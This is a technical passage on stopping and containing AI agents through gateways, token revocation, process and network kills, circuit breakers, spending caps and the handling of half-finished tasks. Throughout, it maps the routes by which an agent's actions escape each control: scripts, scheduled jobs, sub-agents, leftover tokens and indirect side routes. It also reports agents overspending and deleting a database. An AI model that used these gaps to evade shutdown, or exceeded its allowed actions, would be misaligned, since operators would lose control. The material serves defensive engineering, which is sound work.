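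MuleSoft also enforces its stop at the model gateway. A detection policy flags risky traffic, such as a leak of personal data, and a blocking policy cuts the agent off after an administrator reviews the flags and decides to quarantine it. The quarantine has no effect at a model proxy that lacks the blocking policy. The administrator must set both policies to read the agent's identity from the same field of its token, or the flagged identity will not match the blocked one. By default, the detection policy waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem. If the shop's manager missed the first alert, the agent would issue $72,000 in wrong refunds before the next one.

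Blocking model calls takes effect at the agent's next call, but it doesn't stop anything already running. For example, if the agent has started a script that refunds 500 orders one by one, the script will run to the end because it needs no more replies from the model. The agent may also be able to get replies elsewhere, such as from a second provider it has a key for or a small model on the same machine.

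### A gateway for tool calls

A gateway for tool calls is a better place to stop wrong refunds, because it sits between the agent and the payment service. It can refuse refunds from both the script and the model, if both go through it, and the agent can still answer customers. To stop refunds, an engineer adds a rule or a manager changes a flag that the gateway reads. The gateway refuses refunds once the change reaches it, but those it has already passed on will still go through.

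The gateway can't stop an agent that has another way to reach the payment service. For example, a copy of the payment token may remain in a configuration file from early testing, and a script could use it to call the service directly. To prevent this, the shop can replace the token and keep the new one only in the gateway, which attaches it to each refund it approves. The payment service then rejects any request without the new token.

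Some vendors plan to put both kinds of call behind one gateway. SiliconANGLE reported before the release of CrowdStrike's gateway that the product would apply policy to every call, including connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools.

### Credentials

Cancelling the agent's credentials can stop requests that bypass both gateways, because the receiving service checks the credentials itself, but it often takes effect slowly. An agent typically sends an access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one when that expires. In Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, the access token carries its own permissions, expiry time and digital signature. The receiving service checks these and accepts the request without contacting Entra. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security firm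 ERNW, explains that an access token can therefore work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. At the shop's rate of loss, 90 minutes would cost $108,000.

Okta's switch has a similar gap. An administrator disables three records by hand, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Okta has automatic triggers on its roadmap and meanwhile tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure. That procedure should include revoking existing tokens, because an administrator may well assume that disabling the records is enough.

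Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes, but this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It also rejected having services check each token with Entra, because an extra request on every call would add too much overhead. Instead it built continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies a service of events such as an administrator disabling an account, and the service then rejects the affected user's tokens even if they have not expired.

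Microsoft warns that these notifications can take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay on four services, testing each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even when an administrator had explicitly revoked access. Microsoft Graph, a shared interface to Microsoft's services, took from a few seconds to several minutes. Three runs are too few for reliable averages, but they show that operators cannot count on instant revocation.

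Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 Microsoft services and could inspect 740 of them, of which only 33 showed support for CAE. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys, were not among them. Even where a service supports CAE, the client program has to request a revocable token, and Microsoft's own programs often didn't. Microsoft is extending the system, most recently to its Power Platform in August 2026, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) still finds coverage considerably worse than Microsoft suggests.

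CAE can also make a missed revocation worse. Because Microsoft relies on notifications instead of expiry, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours, although ERNW found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services. Removing an account from a group does not trigger a notification, and Microsoft says the change can take up to a day to apply. In an emergency, an administrator should disable the account instead. If that turns out to be a mistake, re-enabling the account typically takes 15 minutes to take effect in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 in Exchange.

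Those figures are for people's accounts. An agent may use a person's account, but it can also have its own identity as an application. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, fast revocation for applications works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. It excludes managed identities, which Azure maintains so that developers don't have to store passwords. If an agent has a managed identity, the operator should expect to wait for its tokens to expire.

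Where fast revocation works, an administrator can trigger it by marking the application as compromised, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Blocking new sign-ins requires a separate policy. The administrator also has to know whose identity the token carries. In an undated test, michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* found that deleting an application's identity did not stop requests from a user signed in through it, but blocking the user eventually did.

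### The process, the container and the network

Someone with control of the machine can kill the agent's process (the running program), as Summer Yue did when she ran to her Mac mini to save her inbox. Killing the process takes seconds, but programs the agent started may keep running, and many servers automatically restart a program that stops. If the agent runs in a container, which isolates a program and everything it starts, an engineer can stop them all together but must also turn off the automatic restart.

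An engineer can also cut the machine off from the network. This blocks network access for every program on it, including ones nobody knew about, but doesn't stop requests already sent or jobs running elsewhere. If the agent controls its machine, it may be able to undo a block set there, so it is safer to set the block on a separate device. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. CrowdStrike offers a preventive control for managed endpoints, where administrators list the agents that may run and the software blocks all others.

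When an agent runs on a vendor's platform, the operator has no process to kill and must use the vendor's controls. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, global, AI and Power Platform administrators can run a command that quarantines an agent, so that people can still see it but cannot use it. On older "classic" chatbots, the command reports success but the chatbot stays available. An administrator should therefore message an agent after quarantining it, to check that it no longer answers. Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to use the Microsoft 365 admin centre to block Copilot Studio agents, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft adds admin controls to block or delete custom Copilot agents* (2026).

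### Complete mediation

A control has complete mediation over a side effect if every route by which the agent can cause that effect passes through the control, and the control can block it. This includes routes through anything the agent starts, schedules or delegates. An operator can test for this by drawing a diagram of its systems and crossing out the control. If a path still leads from the agent to the side effect, mediation is incomplete. The shop may well have complete mediation over refunds but not over email.

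Even if the shop's gateway refuses every refund the agent requests, a script can bypass it by using the agent's payment token directly. If the staff's refund software shares that token, the payment service cannot distinguish the script's requests from the staff's. Cancelling the token would stop both, so the manager may hesitate to act on a suspicion. Giving each agent its own credential lets the manager cut off an agent without stopping the staff's software. MuleSoft similarly tells customers to register each agent under a unique identifier, so that a quarantine applies to the right agent.

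The agent may also have a second route to the same system. If a nightly program refunds every order marked "returned", and the agent can edit order records, it can trigger refunds without calling the refund tool. Only the edit passes through the gateway, and it looks harmless. An engineer who draws the diagram from the agent's list of tools will miss this route, because the nightly program is not on the list.

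A scheduled job can also run after the agent has been stopped. If the agent has set up a batch of refunds for midnight, the job may run under the scheduler's identity. Blocking the agent's identity, revoking its token or killing its process doesn't remove the job. The shop needs a record of the jobs its agents create and a way to suspend them.

A sub-agent with its own identity can get past a rule that blocks only its parent. A rule that allows refunds only from callers on an approved list would stop the sub-agent, even if nobody knew it existed.

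All these routes go through the payment service. If the shop can switch off refunds there, it has complete mediation over refunds made through that service. Switching them off also stops refunds by staff. If another company runs the service, the shop can use only the controls that company provides.

### When the switch is unreachable

A control fails open if the agent keeps running when it cannot reach its flag service, and fails closed if the agent stops. Hemingway recommends failing closed, but in the sample code the agent runs if the kill setting is missing. If an engineer misspelled the agent's identifier when creating the setting, the switch would never work.

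If the flag service is down for 20 minutes, failing closed costs the shop $6,000 in lost service. Failing open usually costs nothing, but it costs $24,000 if the refund fault is active, because the manager's button has no effect during the outage. Failing closed is therefore cheaper on average only if more than one outage in four coincides with such a fault.

Few shops have faults that often, so on these figures it is better to leave the agent on. However, an outage and a fault can share a cause, as when a runaway agent overloads the flag service. The shop can also decide separately for each tool whether to turn it off during an outage. If turning off only the refund tool costs $20 a minute, failing closed costs $400 per outage, which is worthwhile if more than one outage in 60 coincides with a fault.

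As a compromise, the program can keep using the last value it read for, say, five minutes, and then turn the refund tool off. A stop already in force stays in force during the outage, and short interruptions don't affect customers. If the manager presses the button during the outage, refunds continue for at most five minutes and cost up to $6,000. A program that has just started has no stored value, so it should start with refunds off.

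A gateway normally fails closed, because calls that must pass through it have no other way out. Engineers sometimes add a direct route for outages, which lets the agent bypass the switch. Self-contained tokens fail open, because a service that never receives the revocation notice accepts the token until it expires.

### One switch or several

Critics doubt that one button can contain an incident that spans many systems. Subin reports the argument that an emergency stop is far too complicated to implement across systems, data centres and complex models. Smith (2026) declares the kill switch dead and favours containment in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Slashdot quotes Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner, who calls the kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Kaushik says that how well it works depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which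 systems it covers, and whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security tools.

The critics are right that any single layer can fail, as the script, the nightly program and the midnight job show. The usual reply is that several layers can compensate for each other's failures. Analysts in the same report recommend combining a kill switch with tools that find unauthorised agents and monitor what agents do.

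Layering controls works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of two layers misses 10% of incidents and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But a block at a model gateway and a revoked token both depend on the agent's identity, so a sub-agent with a different identity can escape both. Adding a network block would help if the sub-agent runs on the same machine as the agent, but adding another identity-based control would not.

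To stop the faulty refunds, the shop should first refuse refunds at the tool gateway, then revoke the agent's tokens, stop its container and look for scheduled jobs. Different staff may have to carry out these steps, so the shop should know in advance whom to call.

| Layer | What it blocks | What escapes | Time to take effect | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator flag | The next model call or tool call | Steps under way; programs that don't read the flag | Next check, usually seconds | Duty manager or engineer |
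| Model gateway | New decisions by the model | Running scripts; scheduled jobs; other models | Next model call | Security or platform administrator |
| Tool gateway | Chosen side effects | Direct routes to the service; calls already passed on | Next tool call after the change arrives | Platform engineer, or a manager with a flag |
| Credentials | Requests that use the agent's identity | Shared or separate credentials; tokens still valid | Seconds to 15 minutes with CAE; up to 90 minutes for ordinary Entra tokens | Identity administrator |
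| Process or container | Programs running there | Jobs and sub-agents elsewhere; automatic restarts | Seconds | Infrastructure engineer |
| Network | New traffic from the machine | Requests already sent; jobs elsewhere | Usually seconds | Network or security engineer |

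## Circuit breakers on action rates and spending

Most of the outside stops described so far depend on a person to notice a fault and decide what to do. A circuit breaker, such as the shop's limit of 50 refunds in five minutes, triggers automatically. It works only if the shop counts the right thing, sets a sensible limit and keeps the count up to date.

### Closed, open and half-open

A closed electrical circuit carries current and an open one doesn't, and software breakers use the same terms. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

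- *Closed*: Calls go through while the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a limit within a set period, the breaker opens.
- *Open*: The breaker refuses every call immediately and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
- *Half-open*: The breaker lets a few trial calls through. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes and the count returns to zero. If any of them fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

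The half-open state suits a remote service that recovers by itself, but it would be dangerous at the shop because the payment service reports wrong refunds as successes. Suppose the gateway counts refunds, opens the breaker at 50, waits ten minutes and allows five trial refunds. All five succeed, the breaker closes, and the agent issues another 50 in less than two minutes. Each cycle takes about 12 minutes, so the shop pays out roughly 275 wrong refunds an hour, or $11,000. It would lose $72,000 an hour with no breaker, but even with this one the losses continue all night.

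A breaker on an agent's side effects should stay open until a person has checked the cause and closed it. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* recommends letting operations staff trip or reset breakers by hand, which also lets the duty manager open one before it trips automatically.

An open breaker needs a fallback, as any switched-off tool does. If the agent receives only an error message, it may retry or look for another way to pay the customer.

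### What to count

| Quantity | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | A sudden burst of refunds or emails | Wrong actions at the normal pace |
| Repeated identical calls | An agent stuck on one step | A loop that changes a detail each time |
| Money moved | Large refunds as well as frequent ones | Harm without a price, such as a leaked address |
| Model cost | An agent that keeps calling the model without finishing | Cheap calls with expensive effects |
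| Distinct customers affected | A fault that spreads across many accounts | Repeated harm to one customer |

For the shop's agent, the number and value of refunds are better measures than model cost. Operators often start with model cost because model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. But the agent might use only a few cents' worth of tokens to issue a mistaken $40 refund, which would barely increase the model bill.

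Repeated calls are a good sign that an agent is stuck. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent at a financial-services company encountered a corrupted value in a ledger, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Even a traditional breaker on the formatting tool might have stopped this, because the tool was reporting failures.

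The orchestrator counts identical calls by comparing each call's tool and arguments with those of recent calls. The limit should differ by tool, since looking up the same order three times is normal but refunding it three times is not.

All copies of the orchestrator also need to share one count. If the shop runs ten copies and each allows 50 refunds, the agent can issue 500 before every breaker trips. Counting at the gateway avoids this if all refunds pass through it.

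### The token bucket

A token bucket limits how fast an agent can act while still allowing short bursts. Its tokens are permits, unrelated to access tokens or the tokens that model providers charge for. The bucket has a capacity of *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per minute. Each action removes one token, and if the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the action. The bucket therefore allows at most *B* + *r* × *t* actions in *t* minutes.

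Suppose the shop's bucket holds 20 tokens and gains five a minute. After a quiet spell, 20 customers can get refunds at once. When the fault begins, the agent uses 30 tokens a minute, so the bucket loses 25 a minute and is empty after 48 seconds. From then on, the agent can issue only five refunds a minute. Over the 38-minute incident, at most 20 + 5 × 38 = 210 refunds go out, costing $8,400 instead of $45,600.

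The bucket only slows the agent, but a breaker that counts refusals can stop it. During the fault, the gateway refuses 25 refunds a minute, so a breaker that opens after 50 refusals would trip two minutes after the bucket empties.

Anthropic uses a token bucket for its model service. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, capacity refills continuously, and a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second. A counter that resets at fixed times is easier to build, but it allows up to twice the limit in a short period around a reset. If the shop's limit of 50 refunds resets every five minutes, the agent can issue 50 just before a reset and 50 just after.

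### ServiceNow's thresholds

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, such as IT support tickets. A customer can set a trigger that starts an AI agent whenever a record meets a condition. If the condition is wrong, one ticket may start the agent repeatedly, and the customer pays each time. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a control for this problem that, despite its name, is a slow circuit breaker.

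The software logs each time a trigger fires, and a job examines the log once a day. With the default settings, the job works as follows:

1. It marks a record as breaching if the trigger fired on it five times in 24 hours.
2. It treats the day as a runaway if at least 25 records breached.
3. It emails a warning on each runaway day. On the third in a row, it also disables the trigger, but only in "enforce" mode.

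By default, ServiceNow's "kill switch" runs in "warn only" mode, which sends a daily email but never disables anything.

In enforce mode, a runaway makes at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 activations before the job disables it. There is no maximum, so a trigger that fires 200 times a day on each of 1,000 records would reach 600,000.

A trigger that fires 200 times a day on each of 24 records makes 4,800 activations a day without tripping the breaker or even producing a warning, because the job needs 25 breaching records. A fault that skips every third day doesn't lead to a shutdown either. If an administrator re-enables a disabled trigger without fixing the condition, the count starts again at day one.

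These settings make some sense for preventing wasted charges without interrupting busy agents, but they would be much too slow for an agent that emails customers or moves money. Customers can change all the thresholds, and lowering the minimum number of records to one would catch the 24-record case, but the job still runs only once a day. A better addition would be a limit on the trigger's total activations, checked each time it fires. At 4,800 activations a day, a limit of 1,000 would stop the runaway after five hours.

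### Why spending limits overshoot

A spending limit is a circuit breaker that trips on money spent, but it can trip long after the agent has passed the limit. One cause is late billing data. The overshoot is roughly the rate of spending times the delay, so an agent that spends $20 a minute overshoots by $200 with a ten-minute delay and by $14,400 with a 12-hour delay. AWS updates the data in its Budgets service up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the limit before it notifies the customer.

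InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an AWS customer gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent chose five large machines with 48 processors each, then ran its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicate sets of equipment. The customer noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

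The network engineer Lan Tian published the case with chat logs, so it is unusually detailed, but its accuracy is not certain. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) notes that the cost and the number of machines come from the agent's own statements. Some readers also suspect that an impostor wrote the customer's later messages.

Counting actions would have revealed the problem much sooner. AWS's activity log records a machine launch within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear. A breaker can therefore estimate spending by counting launches and multiplying by the price of each machine.

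Another cause is mistaking an alert for a cap. In the forum post *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes setting a £5 budget alert on Google Cloud before training a model overnight. The alert did not stop the job, and the bill was £11,550.

Prepaid balances can mislead people in a similar way. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, caught an agent wasting $1,000 of tokens in one weekend. Jenkins had set the balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026). A balance that refills automatically limits spending only if the refills are capped too. Google offers a monthly cap on refills (*Billing*).

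Agents can overspend even when the balance is accurate and updates instantly, if many workers check it at once. Suppose $5 remains and 50 workers are each about to make a $2 model call. Each one checks the balance, sees $5 and goes ahead. Together they spend $100, although the balance could cover only two calls.

Anthropic sells a gateway for company use of its Claude apps. The gateway checks a developer's recorded spending before each request but adds the new cost only after the response, so several requests sent close together can all pass the check and exceed the spending limit. Anthropic describes its cost estimates as "a circuit breaker rather than an invoice". By default, the gateway also lets requests through if it cannot reach the database that holds the spending records. A limit set for the whole organisation applies to each person separately, so a company with 40 developers that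 sets a limit of $500 a month has allowed $20,000 a month in total.

Reserving money before each call closes the gap between checking and spending:

1. The worker asks to reserve the most the call could cost, here $2.
2. The database checks the balance and deducts the $2 in a single step, so no other worker can use the same money.
3. If the balance is too low, the database refuses and the worker makes no call.
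4. After the call, the worker records the actual cost and returns any difference.

With $5 left, two workers get reservations and the other 48 do not. If each call then costs $1.50, the two workers return $1 in total, which brings the balance to $2 and lets one more worker go ahead.

The reservation has to cover the most an action could cost. For a model call, software can estimate this by counting the input beforehand and setting a maximum length for the output. If the estimate is too low, spending can still exceed the limit, and if it is much too high, workers will sit idle while money remains. If a worker crashes and leaves a reservation behind, the database should keep that money reserved until someone establishes whether the call went through, because the provider may still charge for it.

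### Which budgets stop usage

Most large providers now offer a spending limit that blocks further use, but on some services the customer has to turn it on. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* both distinguish these limits from alerts. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap that rejects requests once a workspace reaches it. The other limits differ in how much use they still allow after they are reached.

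| Service | At the limit | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Sends an alert, or rejects requests if the customer has turned on a hard limit | A small amount of use while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic API | Pauses use | Agent sessions hosted by Anthropic, if the limit is only on the default workspace |
| Google Gemini API | Blocks further use by the project | About ten minutes of use; batch jobs and agent sessions |
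| Google Cloud | Sends an alert, or pauses one service in one project if the customer has chosen a spend cap | Requests in progress; storage and machines already running |
| AWS Budgets | Sends an alert, or takes an action the customer has set up, such as blocking new resources | Hours of spending before the update; resources already running |

A provider's maximum spending limit may be too high to be useful. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 for its lowest standard tier and $200,000 for its highest, so a company on the highest tier needs to set its own lower limit for a small experiment. Google added project spending caps to the Gemini API in March 2026, but they have a ten-minute delay, and customers pay for any overshoot during that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

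Resetting a cap is also risky. On Google Cloud, if someone lifts a spend cap by hand, it won't trip again that month unless they also raise the amount. A manager who lifts it after a false alarm on the 3rd could have no cap for the next four weeks.

Providers also change how their limits work. In the forum thread *How monthly usage limit works*, an OpenAI customer with a $20 hard limit reported spending almost $90 while the service kept accepting calls. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer wrote that OpenAI support had confirmed project limits only triggered notifications. OpenAI now offers hard limits for projects again. An operator can check the current behaviour by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test project and trying to spend past it.

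### Choosing a limit

A low limit stops faults early but also trips on busy days. To choose a limit, the shop can replay a year of past refunds against several options and count how often each would have tripped needlessly. It then has to estimate how much harm a false trip would do and what kinds of fault to expect.

Suppose a false trip blocks refunds for 15 minutes and costs $20 a minute, or $300 in total. The shop expects one fast fault a year, at 30 wrong refunds a minute, and one slow fault, at eight a minute. If the breaker misses the fast fault, the fault costs $45,600, as before. If it misses the slow one, the clerk takes two hours to stop it, and 960 wrong refunds cost $38,400. The gateway counts refunds and blocks the next one itself, so none go out after the breaker trips. The numbers of false trips are invented, and the count during a fault excludes legitimate refunds.

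| Limit in five minutes | False trips a year | Cost of false trips | Cost of fast fault | Cost of slow fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | $18,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 50 | 6 | $1,800 | $2,000 | $38,400 | $42,200 |
| 100 | 1 | $300 | $4,000 | $38,400 | $42,700 |
| 200 | 0 | $0 | $45,600 | $38,400 | $84,000 |

The limit of 200 catches neither fault, because even the fast one produces only 150 refunds in five minutes. The limit of 25 costs the least because it is the only one that catches the slow fault, which produces 40. But it would trip falsely more than once a week, and staff might start closing the breaker without checking.

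Adding a second limit over a longer period works better. Suppose the shop keeps the limit of 50 in five minutes and adds one of 200 in an hour. The new limit causes four more false trips a year, but the slow fault now trips the breaker after 25 minutes and costs $8,000. The total falls to $13,000, with ten false trips instead of 60.

The answer depends heavily on how often the shop expects each fault. If the slow fault came once in ten years, the limit of 50 alone would cost $7,640 a year on average, compared with $19,100 for the limit of 25. Most operators have too few incidents to estimate these rates well, but they can check whether a limit would catch the faults they worry about most.

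ServiceNow's warn-only mode is useful for this stage. An operator can run a new breaker in this mode for a few weeks, see when it would have tripped, and then turn on enforcement. A few ordinary weeks won't include peaks such as the Christmas rush or a planned sale, so the operator may need to raise the limit temporarily for those. A low limit also causes less disruption if the breaker's first response is mild. For example, the breaker could first restrict the agent to drafting refunds for staff to approve, and block refunds completely only at a higher count.

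### One large action or many slow ones

A limit on the number of refunds counts a $4,000 refund the same as a $40 one. If the agent has a bulk tool, a single call could refund every order from March. Per-minute limits don't help when the first action does the damage, and one agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

The gateway therefore also needs limits on individual actions. It could send any refund above $200 to a member of staff and refuse any bulk call that affects more than ten orders. AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, quoted by InfoQ, recommends a rule that stops agents from launching expensive machine types. Such a rule would have blocked the DN42 agent's first launch, before there was any spending to count.

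An agent may get around a single-action cap by splitting the action, even if it isn't trying to evade the cap. After the gateway refuses a $500 refund, the agent might issue three smaller ones to satisfy the customer. The shop can prevent this by also limiting total refunds on an order to the amount the customer paid.

Slow faults, by contrast, can escape a rate limit because each action is small and the rate never looks unusual. The token bucket described earlier allows five refunds a minute indefinitely. Over a 48-hour weekend, that comes to 14,420 refunds and $576,800. A cap of 500 refunds a day would limit the loss to $40,000. Hemingway retells a thinly sourced story of two agents that messaged each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. If it is true, they spent only about $3 a minute, which many per-minute limits would allow.

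A fault can stay below any limits the shop chooses. The shop may do better to count something that should almost never happen. Its policy allows refunds only for returned goods, so the gateway could count refunds on orders with no recorded return. A breaker set to trip at the fifth such refund would stop the fast fault within ten seconds, and it would also stop a slow one, however long that took to reach five. It would miss a different kind of fault, such as refunding the wrong amount for returned goods.

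## What happens to a task that is stopped halfway

When a circuit breaker trips or a manager uses the kill switch, the agent is usually partway through several tasks. Stopping a task prevents its next step but doesn't undo the steps already completed, so a customer can end up with a cancelled order and no refund.

A stopped task is in a safe state if it can wait for someone to attend to it without causing further harm. Many states are safe only for a while. A customer can wait a day for a refund, but a seat that an airline is holding for 20 minutes goes back on sale after that.

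### Killing, draining and pausing

Machine builders face the same problem, because a machine that loses power can keep moving. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the international standard IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* both summarise. Each category has a counterpart for agents. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 halts the machine under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 also halts it under control but leaves the power on.

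| Machine | Agent | What happens to in-flight tasks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Kill | They take no further steps, and no cleanup runs | Some stop in an unsafe state |
| Category 1 | Drain | Each continues to the nearest safe state, then the agent loses its access | A faulty agent keeps acting in the meantime |
| Category 2 | Pause | Each waits with its memory and access intact | Circumstances change during the wait |

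Schneider Electric says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, rules out category 2 for switching off in dangerous situations. A machine that still has power can start again, and so can a paused agent that still has its access tokens. According to Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, the drive keeps monitoring the motor's position in category 2. The operator of a paused agent should likewise check that it is doing nothing.

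For the shop's refund fault, killing the running tasks is better than draining them. At 30 wrong refunds a minute, draining for two minutes would cost another $2,400, and stopping a conversation before its refund leaves little work half done. Draining suits tasks with several dependent steps, but it needs a deadline, after which the operator kills whatever is still running.

Temporal, a platform for running long multi-step tasks, lets users cancel or terminate a task. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* explains that a cancelled task receives the request and can undo steps or notify other systems before it closes. A terminated task closes immediately and runs no cleanup. Temporal's *Cancellation* recommends terminating only tasks that are stuck. Steps already running on other machines continue after termination, according to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we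 do terminate and cancel a workflow?*

Pausing a task can also leave parts of it running. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* warns that running steps continue and timeouts keep counting down. The meaning of "pause" varies between products. In Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*, a pause only prevents new runs from starting and lets existing runs finish, so it is closer to a drain.

### Changing a booking in six steps

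Suppose a travel company's agent moves a traveller from a $300 seat to a $380 one:

1. It places a 20-minute hold on the new seat.
2. It cancels the old seat.
3. It charges $380, and the airline issues the new ticket.
4. It refunds $300 for the old seat.
5. It updates the company's booking record.
6. It emails the new itinerary to the traveller.

The table shows what each kind of stop leaves behind. The last column gives a compensating action, a new action that makes up for a completed step.

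| Last step completed | Kill | Drain | One-hour pause | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold | Old seat intact; hold lapses | Releases the hold | Old seat intact; hold has lapsed | Release the hold |
| 2. Cancel | An unpaid hold, then no seat | Runs steps 3 to 6 | No seat | Buy the old seat back at today's fare, if it is still free |
| 3. Charge | New ticket, but $300 owed | Runs steps 4 to 6 | $300 arrives an hour late | Cancel the new ticket and refund $380 |
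| 4. Refund | Record shows the old flight | Runs steps 5 and 6 | Record is wrong for an hour | Charge $300 again, if the card allows it |
| 5. Record | Traveller doesn't know of the change | Sends the email | Traveller learns an hour late | Restore the old entry |
| 6. Email | Nothing unfinished | Nothing to do | Nothing unfinished | Send a correction |

The worst moment to stop is just after step 2, when the traveller has given up one seat and not yet paid for the other. The task can safely stay stopped for days after step 3, 4 or 5 if the flight leaves next month, but not if it leaves tonight and the traveller still plans to catch the old flight.

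Step 2 is also the point of no return, because another customer can buy the old seat. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls such a step the pivot. Compensating actions can undo the steps before the pivot, but once the pivot succeeds, the system has to complete all the remaining steps, so it must be able to retry them safely until they succeed.

The charge in step 3 does not meet that condition, since the traveller's bank may decline it however often the agent tries. The company should therefore charge the card before cancelling the old seat, so that the traveller keeps the original booking if the bank declines. A kill between the charge and the cancellation leaves the traveller with two seats and $380 out of pocket, but that is easier to fix than having no seat. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* gives the general rule of taking irreversible steps only after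 every critical check has succeeded.

### Undoing completed steps

Compensating actions come from database research. Long transactions tie up a database's resources and delay shorter ones, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

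Amending a completed step does not always reverse it fully, as erasing it would. Buying back the old seat, for example, may cost more than $300. Microsoft warns in its guidance on compensation that restoring an old copy of a record can overwrite a change someone else has made since. Microsoft also recommends leaving some choices to people. If a customer has booked three flights but the hotel is full, offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights automatically.

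A compensating action can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. If the manager revoked the agent's tokens and switched off refunds at the gateway during an emergency stop, the agent can't refund the $380. The cleanup program needs its own credentials and a gateway rule that lets it issue those refunds.

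Developers should choose the compensating action in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to find the right action and its inputs, because the model may make them up. Few researchers have worked on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

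Another approach is to delay actions that nobody can undo. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that holds back irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday and then sends a confirmation email. The flight hold is refundable and the hotel can be cancelled for a fee, but the email can't be unsent, so the software has to hold it until the bookings are settled. If the agent is stopped before then, the software can discard the email. Some steps can't be delayed, however. The booking agent can't postpone its hold on the new seat, because it has to know that the seat is available before it cancels the old one.

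### Actions that continue after a stop

The table of six steps assumes that a stopped task takes no further action. Developers usually build an orchestrator with a framework, a library of ready-made code, and rely on its controls for requiring approval, cancelling a run or setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks and found that none reliably held back every action.

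For each control, Khan wrote the smallest program that could reveal a failure and decided beforehand what would count as one. These tests used no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks' code.

| Failure | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during an approval pause | The agent asks staff to approve the new itinerary, and the old seat is cancelled before they answer | LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
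| An action runs twice on resume | The agent charges the card, waits for approval to continue, then charges it again | LangGraph (both versions) |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | The manager sees that the run is cancelled, and the refund then goes out | All six, in some cases only for certain kinds of tool |
| An action takes effect after a timeout | The orchestrator reports that the charge timed out, and it then goes through | LangGraph (both versions), Microsoft Agent Framework |

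The sixth framework, CrewAI, has no approval step before an action and only collects feedback afterwards. The five frameworks with the approval failure represent only four designs, because two of them are versions of LangGraph in different programming languages.

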